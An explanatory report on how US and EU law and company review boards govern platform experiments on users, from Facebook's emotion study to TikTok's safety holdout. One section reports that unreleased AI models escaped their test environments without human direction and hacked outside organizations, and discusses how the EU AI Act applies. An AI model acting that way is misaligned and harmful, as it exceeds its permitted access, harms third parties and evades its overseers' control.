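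Other states' research statutes vary in what they cover. Virginia's defines research almost as the federal rules do and isn't limited to federally funded work, so it raises much the same questions as Maryland's. New York's covers psychological as well as medical research, but only where the researcher intervenes "upon the body of the subject", a condition that is hard to apply to an experiment that reorders a user's feed. California's covers medical experiments. None of the three seems to have come up in a case about a platform's experiment.

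### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice, including leaving out information, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

On July 3, 2014, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, complained to the FTC about the emotion study. EPIC's *In re* summarizes the central charge, that Facebook had not told users they might be subjects of behavioral tests. Facebook's data policy of September 2011 listed uses such as security, location features, measuring ads and suggesting friends, but did not mention research or testing. Facebook added both in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

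EPIC also charged that Facebook had told users it shared their data with friends, advertisers and developers, when it had also shared data with university researchers. This is hard to reconcile with Cornell's account, in which Hancock saw only results. If Cornell was right, Facebook had little sharing of personal data to conceal.

The third charge was that Facebook had broken a consent order, a binding settlement in which it had promised the FTC not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A breach could have led to fines, but the study took place before the order, which dates from July 2012 (Kopytoff, 2014). EPIC asked the FTC to make Facebook publish its News Feed algorithm, which would have gone well beyond correcting a privacy policy. Two weeks later, according to EPIC, Senator Mark Warner also asked for an investigation because it was unclear whether users had had a proper chance to opt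 in or out.

Grimmelmann and Henry (2014) sent the FTC a letter that relied less on data and more on the experiment itself. Grimmelmann (2014) explains in *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* that they also wrote to PNAS and the federal research office because responsibility was spread across the journal, Cornell and Facebook. To show that the omission mattered to consumers, they cited a survey by two Microsoft researchers in which 57 percent of respondents who had heard of the study would not have wanted someone they cared about to take part. The survey is useful evidence, but it does not show that people would have used Facebook differently had they known.

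The professors also argued that the experiment was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Users could not avoid an experiment they knew nothing about, and the professors saw no benefit to them from pure research. Injury was harder to show, because emotional impact ordinarily does not make a practice unfair under FTC policy. The professors therefore had to compare the study to an unwarranted health risk, which seems a stretch for effects as small as a few words in ten thousand. Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists wrote in *Nature* that month that the study was not an egregious breach of ethics or law, and warned against penalizing Facebook for publishing what it learned.

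Grimmelmann and Henry proposed a remedy that went further than the usual privacy settlement. They wanted the FTC to require informed consent, with waivers where the Common Rule would allow them, and review by a group that included user representatives and whose refusals Facebook's management could not overrule.

The FTC took no public action on the study. In its *Challenge to FTC/Facebook 2019 Settlement*, EPIC complains that the agency did not enforce the consent order once in the eight years after announcing it. In July 2019 the FTC obtained $5 billion from Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their personal information (FTC 2019). The settlement did not concern experiments, but EPIC objected that it would wipe out more than 26,000 pending complaints. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, which probably ended any chance of action on the 2014 complaint.

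Even a successful deception case would have had limited effect, because deception law mainly concerns what a company tells people. A platform can do much to protect itself by adding a sentence to its policy, as Facebook did in May 2012, and could then run the same experiment. An unfairness case could reach the experiment itself, but would need proof of real injury. State consumer laws offer a similar route, and New York's suit against TikTok relies on one.

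### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly any use of data about identifiable people. A platform that assigns accounts to groups and records what each one does is using such data, so the GDPR applies to almost every A/B test on users in the EU. But it regulates the use of data and has little to do with what the experiment does to people.

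The company needs a legal basis for using the data. It can ask for consent, show that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user, or rely on a "legitimate interest" that the user's rights do not outweigh. Legitimate interest is the natural choice for product tests, though users have a right to object to it. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this basis less secure, in a case about Meta's combining of Facebook data with data from other sites and apps. The court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest outweighed users' rights in Meta's case, given the scale of the processing and what users could reasonably expect, particularly where the user was a child.

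Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or a specific legal exception to use them. In 2022 the same court held that data count as sensitive if someone can infer such facts from them. A dating site that shows some users worse matches would have trouble avoiding these rules, because its matches usually reveal users' sexual orientation. A social network that recorded only positive and negative words would have a better argument that the rules don't apply, unless it used those words to infer who was depressed.

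The GDPR also relaxes some rules for scientific research, which can include privately funded work. With safeguards such as replacing names with codes, a company may reuse data it collected for another purpose, and EU or national law may permit research on sensitive data without consent. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU bodies on privacy, took the view that research must aim to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests to qualify. An A/B test meant to lengthen users' sessions would not meet that standard.

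Companies therefore have an incentive to call their tests research under the GDPR, which gives research more freedom, but to deny that they are research under the Common Rule in the United States, which imposes duties on research. A company operating in both the United States and Europe could be tempted to describe the same experiment differently in each.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), no outside body normally reviews a company's plan for an experiment. The company must write an impact assessment before using data in ways that are likely to pose a high risk, and it must consult the regulator only if it cannot reduce that risk. Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

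European regulators looked into the emotion study under the weaker law that preceded the GDPR. On July 1, 2014, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office announced that it would work with its Irish counterpart to find out more, and Open Legal Blog Archive (2014) expected the regulators to focus on whether Facebook's terms had given adequate notice. Ireland took the lead because Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin. The British office could fine a company up to £500,000, but one legal blog doubted that it had any power over an Irish-based company. Neither inquiry seems to have led to a public finding against Facebook, and no authority appears to have fined a platform under the GDPR specifically for experimenting on users.

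### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that gives half its European users a new version of a released chatbot can hardly rely on either exclusion, because the chatbot is already on the market.

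Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act, which govern real-world testing, are the closest thing to IRB review in European law on AI. The company must submit a plan to the national regulator and get its approval, which is usually assumed if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. It must register the test, end it within six months (or twelve with an extension), and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Each subject must give informed consent before taking part, after being told the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience, and that they can withdraw without giving a reason. The company must document the consent and give the subject a copy.

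These duties cover only the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act, such as those for hiring, education, credit and emotion recognition from biometric data. The list does not include news feeds, dating matches or ordinary chatbots. A professional network testing a new system for targeting job advertisements would need consent from the people in the test. But Article 60 covers only testing before release. Once the system is on the market, the network could compare two versions of it without asking for consent under Article 61, and most A/B tests take place at that stage.

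Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties on listed high-risk systems until December 2027. The rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so it is unclear how far a regulator could enforce the consent duty before then.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require prior review, but fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. If Facebook repeated the emotion study in Europe today, the GDPR would be a more serious obstacle than Article 5, because the study's tiny average effects would probably fall short of significant harm and measuring mood from text would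 not count as emotion recognition.

### Testing before release

The exclusion for testing before release became publicly disputed in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 31 Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organizations during tests (Fortune, 2026). That day Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, had complained to The Next Web that Brussels learned of the first incident "from a corporate blog".

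Neither incident was a user experiment, since nobody was comparing versions of a service on its users. The dispute is still relevant to user experiments because it concerns when the Act begins to apply to a model that a company is trying out.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act gives this some support, because it treats supplying a system for the developer's "own use" in the EU as putting it into service. But that provision covers systems rather than models, and tests at a laboratory in California are not obviously use in the EU. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty, and thought the Act would need updating if the exclusion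 covered such incidents.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that the exclusion should not protect a company once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and acts on real systems. His reading is the stronger one where outsiders are affected, since the Act already keeps real-world testing within its scope. However, the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escape. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers tests that stay inside the company. A chatbot maker that tries a new model on its own staff could plausibly claim the exclusion. One that offers the model to a small share of the European public probably could not, because even a free, limited release can count as placing a product on the market.

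Lawyers also disagree about how much the Commission could do. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to fine providers. The Act does let the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. Since August 2, 2026, such fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The Commission has since sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

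The table sets out what each law requires of a company that wants to experiment on users.

| Route | Trigger | Outside review beforehand? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules | Testing a medical device, drug or other regulated product on people | Yes, by an IRB, and by the FDA for significant-risk device studies | Rejected data, a halt to the study, court action |
| Maryland statute | Research on people, as the Common Rule defines it, whoever pays | Yes, by an IRB, unless the study is exempt | Court order; the statute sets no fine |
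| FTC Act, Section 5 | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | No | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| GDPR | Use of personal data of people in the EU | Usually no; the company assesses high risks itself | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Real-world testing of a listed high-risk system before release | Yes, by the national regulator | Suspension of the test; fines under national law |
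| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No; the practice is banned | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

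## Setting up review inside the company

The law seldom requires outside review of a user experiment before it runs, so a platform that wants ethics review has to arrange it. It can set up its own committee, pay a commercial IRB (a review board run as a business), or work with a university and rely on its board. The choice affects who can refuse a study and how many of the company's experiments reviewers see.

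### Facebook's committee

In October 2014, a few months after the outcry over its emotion study, Facebook announced a new review process. In *Research at Facebook*, the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed that study. Research would now need an enhanced review before it began if it focused on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, dealt with deeply personal matters, such as emotions, or involved work with academics. Senior researchers would review the work with engineering, legal, privacy and policy staff. The rules covered internal work as well as studies meant for publication.

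Molly Jackman, who managed public policy research at Facebook, gave a fuller account in *Research review at Facebook* (2016). An employee who wanted to run a study proposed it to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product work, such as a test of a button's size or color. Proposals about particular groups or deeply personal topics went to an extended review group of five, with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. The lead could also send the group any other proposal, and Jackman wrote that the company preferred to send too many rather than too few.

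The group weighed a study's likely benefits against its risks to privacy and to vulnerable people, often with advice from other experts inside or outside Facebook. Research could start only when all five members agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible downsides. This rule is stricter on paper than a university board's, which requires only a majority. But Jackman listed benefits to Facebook alongside those to its users and society, while a university board's criteria leave out benefits to the sponsor.

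The weak point is how proposals are sorted for review. Press coverage summarized by the Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, describes managers who could approve a proposal themselves. The five reviewers could reject only the proposals a manager sent them. Managers looked mainly at a study's topic, which is a poor guide to some risks. Facebook's holdout group, which went without protection from clickbait for up to two years, involved no special population or personal subject, so it could easily have passed as routine product work.

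Jackman defended the light review of most studies by saying that academic boards would generally exempt them too, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*. That is plausible for surveys and analysis of old records, but less convincing for experiments on people who don't know they are taking part. Those experiments don't qualify even for today's exemption for harmless behavioral experiments.

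All five members were Facebook employees, and the company declined to name them. Rey Junco, then a professor of education at Iowa State University, saw this as the main problem. "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," he told a meeting in Washington where Jackman presented the process.

Facebook, now Meta, does not seem to have published a later account of the group, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still meets in 2026. Meta has cut other kinds of review. In 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms in new products, and in 2025 it began to automate much of its product risk review.

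### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft's program is older than Facebook's and better documented. Microsoft's research division says the Ethics Review Program began in 2013 and offers guidance, training and reviews to Microsoft teams doing academic research (Microsoft Research, 2021). The program supports an IRB that has been federally registered since 2017. In *Disrupting IRB*, a talk about the program's early years, Tsai (2015) explained that industry labs might have no review process. Her team therefore built an ethics framework and a submission system around the needs of web researchers.

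The program has lasted. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) asks researchers to consider the effects of using a given dataset and also reminds them to consult their IRB. The company revised the program's web page in July 2025, and the page was still online in June 2026.

The program's stated scope is limited to "academic research". Microsoft runs most of its experiments to improve products, and the test that made Bing's results worse would have fallen within that scope only if the team regarded it as academic work. A researcher planning a harmless survey for a conference paper may therefore face more scrutiny than a product team that deliberately makes a service worse.

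Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a committee with more independent members, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC). *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as run within the company but staffed and chaired by outside academics. That goes well beyond the Common Rule, which requires only one outside member. The committee approved the paper's study, in which 4,952 people played a game in groups of four for 15 to 35 minutes.

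The committee has existed since at least 2021. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports approval number 21 008 for a study in which paid volunteers looked at wildlife photographs. The researchers warned them that some pictures might show predators with prey. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) reports a "favorable opinion", number 24001, for a pilot in which 30 DeepMind staff tried a chatbot with adjustable filters on its language. The digits after the year seem to count applications, which would make these the eighth of 2021 and the first of 2024.

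Participants in all three studies gave consent or could decline without penalty, and none of the studies changed a live Google product for its ordinary users. HuBREC seems to work as well as a good university board for the kind of study that university boards already review. Comparing two versions of a chatbot on the public would be a different kind of study, and nothing in these papers suggests that the committee reviews such tests.

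DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a slide presentation by the lab's head of product policy, describes the council as evaluating research, projects and collaborations. The council's remit is wider than HuBREC's and covers the whole range of risks from AI, of which the treatment of research subjects is a small part. Both bodies were active in 2024, but their status in 2026 is unclear.

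### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI used a commercial IRB for its best-known study of how chatbots affect people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the randomized trial. They recruited U.S. adults through CloudResearch, an online service that supplies research participants, and paid $100 to those who finished. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

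The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each pairing of three chatbot versions with three tasks. One version used text, one a neutral voice, and one a voice instructed to be more expressive and emotionally engaging. Participants could either talk about anything, respond to a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or respond to a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology. Surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

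Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39 percent) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly skipped the daily task or returned surveys late, so the results come from unusually persistent participants.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with others. The differences were small. A participant whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.03 points higher on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 points higher on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. The researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so something else may have made the same people both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot. Voice users did slightly better than text users at the same level of use, but the advantage faded among heavy users. No group went without a chatbot, so there is no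 way to tell whether a month of use was better or worse than none.

OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval from WCG IRB, one of the largest commercial boards. Participants explicitly consented to having their conversations analyzed. The consent form and every survey pointed them to mental health support, and the team watched for extreme use but found none. Before sharing any conversations with MIT, OpenAI removed identifying details that participants had accidentally revealed. These are sensible precautions, but Fang and colleagues do not say which ones the board required and which were already planned.

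*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the trial with an analysis of people who were already using the service. Software classified more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content, without any person reading them. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for three months. They also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey and linked them to users' internal account identifiers.

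Phang and colleagues describe the trial as IRB-approved but do not use that description for the platform analysis. They say they protected privacy there by keeping only the categories that the software assigned, not the conversations. The difference has some logic, since the platform analysis only observed people. But it also drew conclusions about the emotional state of people who had not signed up for a study, from conversations they had reason to think were private. An account identifier that the company can link to a person would probably be enough to make these users human subjects under the Common Rule.

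Phang and colleagues also wrote that platform users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in to it, and gave this as one reason for running the trial on recruits. Their company, OpenAI, could turn this into a rule that sorts experiments by what they may do to people, not by whether anyone plans to publish them. The paper does not commit the company to doing so.

### What the government found about commercial boards

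A commercial board follows much the same steps as a university's, but the client pays the fee and can choose another board next time. Sue Coons, who writes on research ethics, quotes Stephen Rosenfeld, a former chief executive of Western IRB, a board now part of WCG. He recalled that when the industry began, people doubted that anyone could do ethical review for profit, because sponsors and scientists paid for it and participants did not. He thought board members meant well, but said they worked within procedures and standards set by the companies running the boards.

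Clients can also shop around for a review board. The genetic testing company 23andMe contacted several before finding a good match to review its protocol. It may have been looking only for expertise, since few boards then knew how to handle online genetic research, but a company that wanted a lenient reviewer could search the same way.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the review system in 2009 by inventing a medical device and sending a protocol for a study of it to three commercial boards. One board approved the protocol, then agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts that the investigators also invented a review board and registered it with the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). OHRP officials said they did not check whether registrations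 were true, lacked the staff to do so, and did not think it worthwhile.

Given this result, Microsoft's listing on the same register shows only that Microsoft submitted a form. OHRP has since added a notice to its website that registration is not evidence of a board's competence. The approval of the fictitious device is more alarming but harder to generalize from, because three boards are a small sample and the worst of them no longer exists.

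The 2023 GAO report covered the whole market. Commercial boards, which GAO calls independent IRBs, reviewed 25 percent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Meanwhile the number of these boards fell, partly because private equity investors had bought and merged them. WCG and its competitor Advarra both grew through such mergers. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Sherrod Brown and Bernie Sanders had asked for the report, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) presented it as evidence that private equity had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO itself reported the worry that a profit motive might lead boards to put volume ahead of care, but did not find that commercial boards made worse decisions than others.

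The federal government has never measured how well any institutional review board protects people. Its inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and they don't check often. The United States has about 2,300 boards. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between 2010 and 2021.

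In a 2024 review, the FDA found that commercial boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. The agency now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years. OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its work on GAO's recommendations. The FDA and OHRP consulted experts on how to measure whether boards protect people but adopted no new measure. GAO still closed that recommendation as implemented.

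Better inspections would still do little to improve the review of platforms' studies. Inspections check compliance with federal rules, and a company that submits a self-funded chatbot study to a commercial board does so voluntarily. If the board reviewed that study poorly, neither agency would have much reason to find out.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, defends commercial boards. It argues that a board that reviews hundreds of similar protocols learns their common faults, so it works faster and more consistently than a university board that sees such a study once a year. It wants academics to be free to choose among accredited boards. This is a good argument for drug trials, but it will apply to feeds and chatbots only if platforms send commercial boards enough studies to build that experience.

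### Relying on a university partner

Fang and colleagues name only WCG as the review board for the OpenAI trial, though seven of its eleven authors worked at MIT. Collaborating with academics doesn't guarantee that their university's board will review the work, as Cornell's decision on the emotion study had already shown.

*IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017) reports that partnerships between review boards and tech companies were growing and that boards were unsure how to handle them. In it, Elizabeth Buchanan, who held a chair in ethics at the University of Wisconsin-Stout, said that industry was sponsoring or joining more and more research.

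Meta's studies of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election come closer to the model. The review board that approved the whole project belonged to NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago that Meta had hired to run the surveys. The outside academics consulted their own universities' boards only about analyzing the data and writing the papers.

When a university's board reviews a joint study, the professor submits the plan, and the board's staff check whether the university is engaged in the research. If it is, the board applies its usual criteria. Its members do not depend on the platform for their salaries, but the board has authority only over the university's people. If the board refuses approval, the professor must withdraw, and the company can run the same experiment without a professor.

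### Independence, reach and transparency

| Arrangement | Who sits | What it reviews | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's extended review group | Five unnamed employees (2016) | Sensitive proposals that research leads send, including product research | A description of the process |
| Microsoft's ethics program and IRB | Not listed on its web page | Academic research by Microsoft teams | A web page and a federal registration number |
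| Google DeepMind's HuBREC | Academics from outside the company | Behavioral studies, in the known cases with recruited volunteers | Approval numbers in papers |
| Commercial IRB, such as WCG | People the board's owner appoints | Whatever the client submits | Approval numbers in papers |
| University partner's IRB | Mostly university staff | Joint studies in which the university is engaged | Approval statements in papers |

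HuBREC has the strongest claim to independence among the company committees, because its members' careers don't depend on the work. That claim would be stronger if DeepMind published who appoints the members, what it pays them and whether an executive can overrule them. University officials may not approve a study that the review board has refused. Facebook's published account contains no such rule. The company requires all five committee members to agree, which gives each of them a veto, but a member whose manager wants the study to go ahead is less free to use it.

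Facebook's process had the widest reach on paper, because every proposal went to a research lead, but the committee could have seen only a small fraction of them. A committee that discussed ten proposals a week would review about 520 a year, which is fewer than one in 300 of the hundreds of thousands of experiments Meta now runs annually. That may be enough if the leads choose the right ones, but outsiders can't check whether they do, because Facebook did not publish how many proposals reached the committee or how many it refused.

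Transparency is poor in all of these arrangements. Approval numbers appear in papers, so the public sees them only for studies that the company decided to publish. Studies that a committee refused, or that it approved and the company then shelved, leave no public record. Control of the findings is a separate problem, but secrecy about reviews makes it worse, because outsiders don't know which studies to ask about.

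These reviewers can refuse a study, but none of them clearly has the power to stop a launch. After a refusal, the company could still release the feature to everybody without a test. The review would then have protected a few thousand people from an experiment, while millions used the untested feature. This gives product teams a reason to skip the study, especially for riskier features.

### The case for keeping review inside

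Speed is the most practical argument for internal review. Many A/B tests last a week or two, so a board that meets once a month could take longer to approve a test than the company takes to run it. Facebook had a trained research lead clear the trivial cases, which is sensible for tests of button colors. Universities similarly let a single reviewer approve a minimal-risk study, but that reviewer belongs to the board and answers to it, while Facebook's research lead worked for the part of the company that wanted the result.

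Defenders of internal review also argue that people who work on a ranking system know which changes affect what millions of people see and which do nothing noticeable, while an outside board might spend its time on trivial changes and miss the important ones. This is a strong reason to have engineers advise reviewers, but a weaker reason to let them decide. The Common Rule already separates advising from deciding for board members with a conflicting interest.

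Companies also worry that outside reviewers might leak unreleased products or work for a competitor. The OpenAI trial suggests that the problem is manageable. An outside board reviewed that study even though its two voice versions used custom instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users did not have. Confidentiality agreements are routine in drug research, where the commercial stakes are at least as high. Reviewers seldom need a platform's source code, which the company might reasonably object to sharing. They usually need to know only what users will see, how long the test will last, what the company will measure, and what would make it stop the test.

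## Judging the risk of a single experiment

Whoever reviews a company's experiment, whether an employee or an outside board, has to turn a product plan into an estimate of harm. The legal test of minimal risk compares a study with the risks of daily life. That helps less than it should here, because a large platform is already part of its users' daily life and may be one of its risks. A reviewer gets further with specific questions:

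- What could go wrong, and how badly?
- Which users would it go wrong for?
- How many people would get the riskier version?
- How long would they have it?
- Does the company already have reason to think one version safer?
- What will the team measure besides engagement?
- What result will end the test early?

Because an A/B test measures an average effect, teams easily overlook who is harmed. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on designing such tests, gives the example of a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away. The average effect of such a change can still be positive.

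Random assignment gives everyone in an experiment the same chance of landing in the worse version, but a 14-year-old who keeps searching for songs about loneliness may have far more to lose there than an adult who watches cooking videos. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes live experiments on how a social network responds to abuse, counts its subjects as fairly chosen because a random number generator picked them. A reviewer can address the difference in risk only by looking at who is in the pool before the draw.

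Some harms will be ones nobody listed. *Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015) warns that A/B tests need close monitoring because they can set off unexpected reactions. The plan therefore has to set a stopping point in advance.

### TikTok's holdout

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which can do harm when someone sees many of them together. A feed that learns from what people watch can produce such runs without anyone intending it, because each sad video someone watches makes the next more likely. TikTok's staff call the result a filter bubble. By early 2022 the company had switched the safeguard on for 90 percent of its US users and left the other 10 percent, about 15 million people, on the old feed as a control group.

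The public learned of that group on August 4, 2026, from a Bloomberg Businessweek story about a confidential TikTok document. The newsletter post *The Headline Shook Me* reprints the full story. Members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Businessweek asked the company about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. The document is under court seal, so outsiders know it mainly through Bloomberg's reporting.

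TikTok's staff found that the system had assigned Nasca's account to the control group on January 25, 2022, less than a month before his death. They reviewed 7,563 videos that the app had shown him in his last two weeks. About 73 percent dealt with themes such as mental health struggles, surviving suicide or sadness after a breakup, but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10 percent broke the rules on suicide and self-harm. The staff wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design".

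One death is not enough to tell what the safeguard would have changed. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the published figures include no comparison with a similar teenager whose feed had the safeguard. A randomized test should be able to provide that comparison, but TikTok has not published the results.

The document is clearer about why the company withheld the safeguard. Staff described the decision as "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people using the app each day, along with other core metrics. They also called backtesting a common way to confirm that a change brings gains. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was routine and meant to check whether safety changes were working as intended. Both accounts may be true, since one holdout can measure safety and engagement together, but the two purposes require groups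 of very different sizes.

TikTok had reason to think the old feed was worse for some people. The Wall Street Journal had studied the algorithm with more than 100 automated accounts. One lingered on posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes 93 percent of the videos in its feed were on sad topics. TikTok acknowledged in a December 2021 announcement that clusters of such videos could be a problem. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, reports that a District of Columbia lawsuit cites an internal TikTok document, according to which users are in a filter bubble after 30 minutes of continuous use. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that the company's own research had validated many concerns about children's safety. These later disclosures don't establish what the holdout's designers had read, though the safeguard's existence suggests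 they saw a danger.

To prevent another such case, the 2023 document recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1 percent of users and cutting each user's time in it "from a half year/full year to 7 days". An update in the document warned that even a group one-tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million US users without the protection. TikTok says it has since refined how it runs such tests but has not explained how.

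A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who had not known of the experiment while he worked there, told the magazine that the control group was much too large. He thought the company should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. Both changes would have been simple. A test that excludes known minors provides less information about them, which matters if the safeguard is mainly for them, but the company could have studied them in a smaller and shorter test.

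In April 2023 a House committee asked TikTok to list every case in which algorithmic A/B testing had harmed its users. TikTok replied on May 4 that its content rules also apply during A/B tests, and did not mention the holdout. This reply did not address the danger the holdout was meant to guard against, since most of the videos in Nasca's feed were within the rules.

### The senators' letter and New York's complaint

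On August 19, 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the heads of TikTok and its US spinoff (U.S. Senate, 2026). They called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved" but accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice. They objected that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and had put minors in the control group.

The letter's 13 questions would make a good checklist for reviewers. The senators asked for the dates of each experiment, the number of minors in each group by age, every metric, and any risk assessment TikTok had made beforehand. They also asked whether the company had considered excluding minors, and told it to identify every US experiment since 2019 that withheld or weakened a protection. TikTok had until September 1 to answer, and no full answer seems to have become public. The company did not respond to a request for comment on the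 letter, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026).

Blackburn told Carville that the Kids Online Safety Act, the senators' own bill, would help prevent such experiments by requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. A Senate committee advanced the bill on August 5. The House had passed a related bill in June that left out that duty because of First Amendment concerns. Even if the duty became law, TikTok could argue that testing a safeguard is part of reasonable care. A court would then have to decide how large and how long a test could reasonably be.

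New York's case goes further than the senators' letter. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 for fraud and deception, and in May 2025 a judge struck some allegations but refused to dismiss any counts, according to Mealey's *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (2025). An amended complaint, unsealed on October 7, 2026, adds allegations about the holdout. James argues that TikTok gave users in such tests an experience it had "made less safe by design", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

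The complaint also describes a second set of tests, involving "Algo Refresh", a tool that lets users reset their recommendations, for instance to get away from unwanted or harmful videos. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who switched it on, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, while they believed they had reset their feeds. The Reuters report *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) adds that the company allegedly compared how long users stayed and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager for digital wellbeing had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

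TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a court filing, it confirmed that part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience" in some tests, but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok kept the safeguard from 10% of US users, including Nasca | Internal document, reported by Businessweek | Documented; TikTok calls the test routine |
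| The design weighed safety against measuring daily users | Same document | Documented in the staff's own words |
| The holdout made users less safe | New York's complaint, reported by Claims Journal | Alleged; TikTok denies it |
| Some users got an "Algo Refresh" that did nothing | New York's complaint, reported by Novak Jones | Alleged; TikTok broadly denies the complaint |
| The safeguard would have prevented Nasca's death | None | Nobody has shown it |
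| How many minors were in the group, and what the test found | Questions in the U.S. Senate letter | Not public |

The placebo claim looks stronger under a consumer protection law because a user of "Algo Refresh" asked for a protection and, if the state is right, got a false impression that it was working. A user in the holdout had not pressed anything or received any particular promise.

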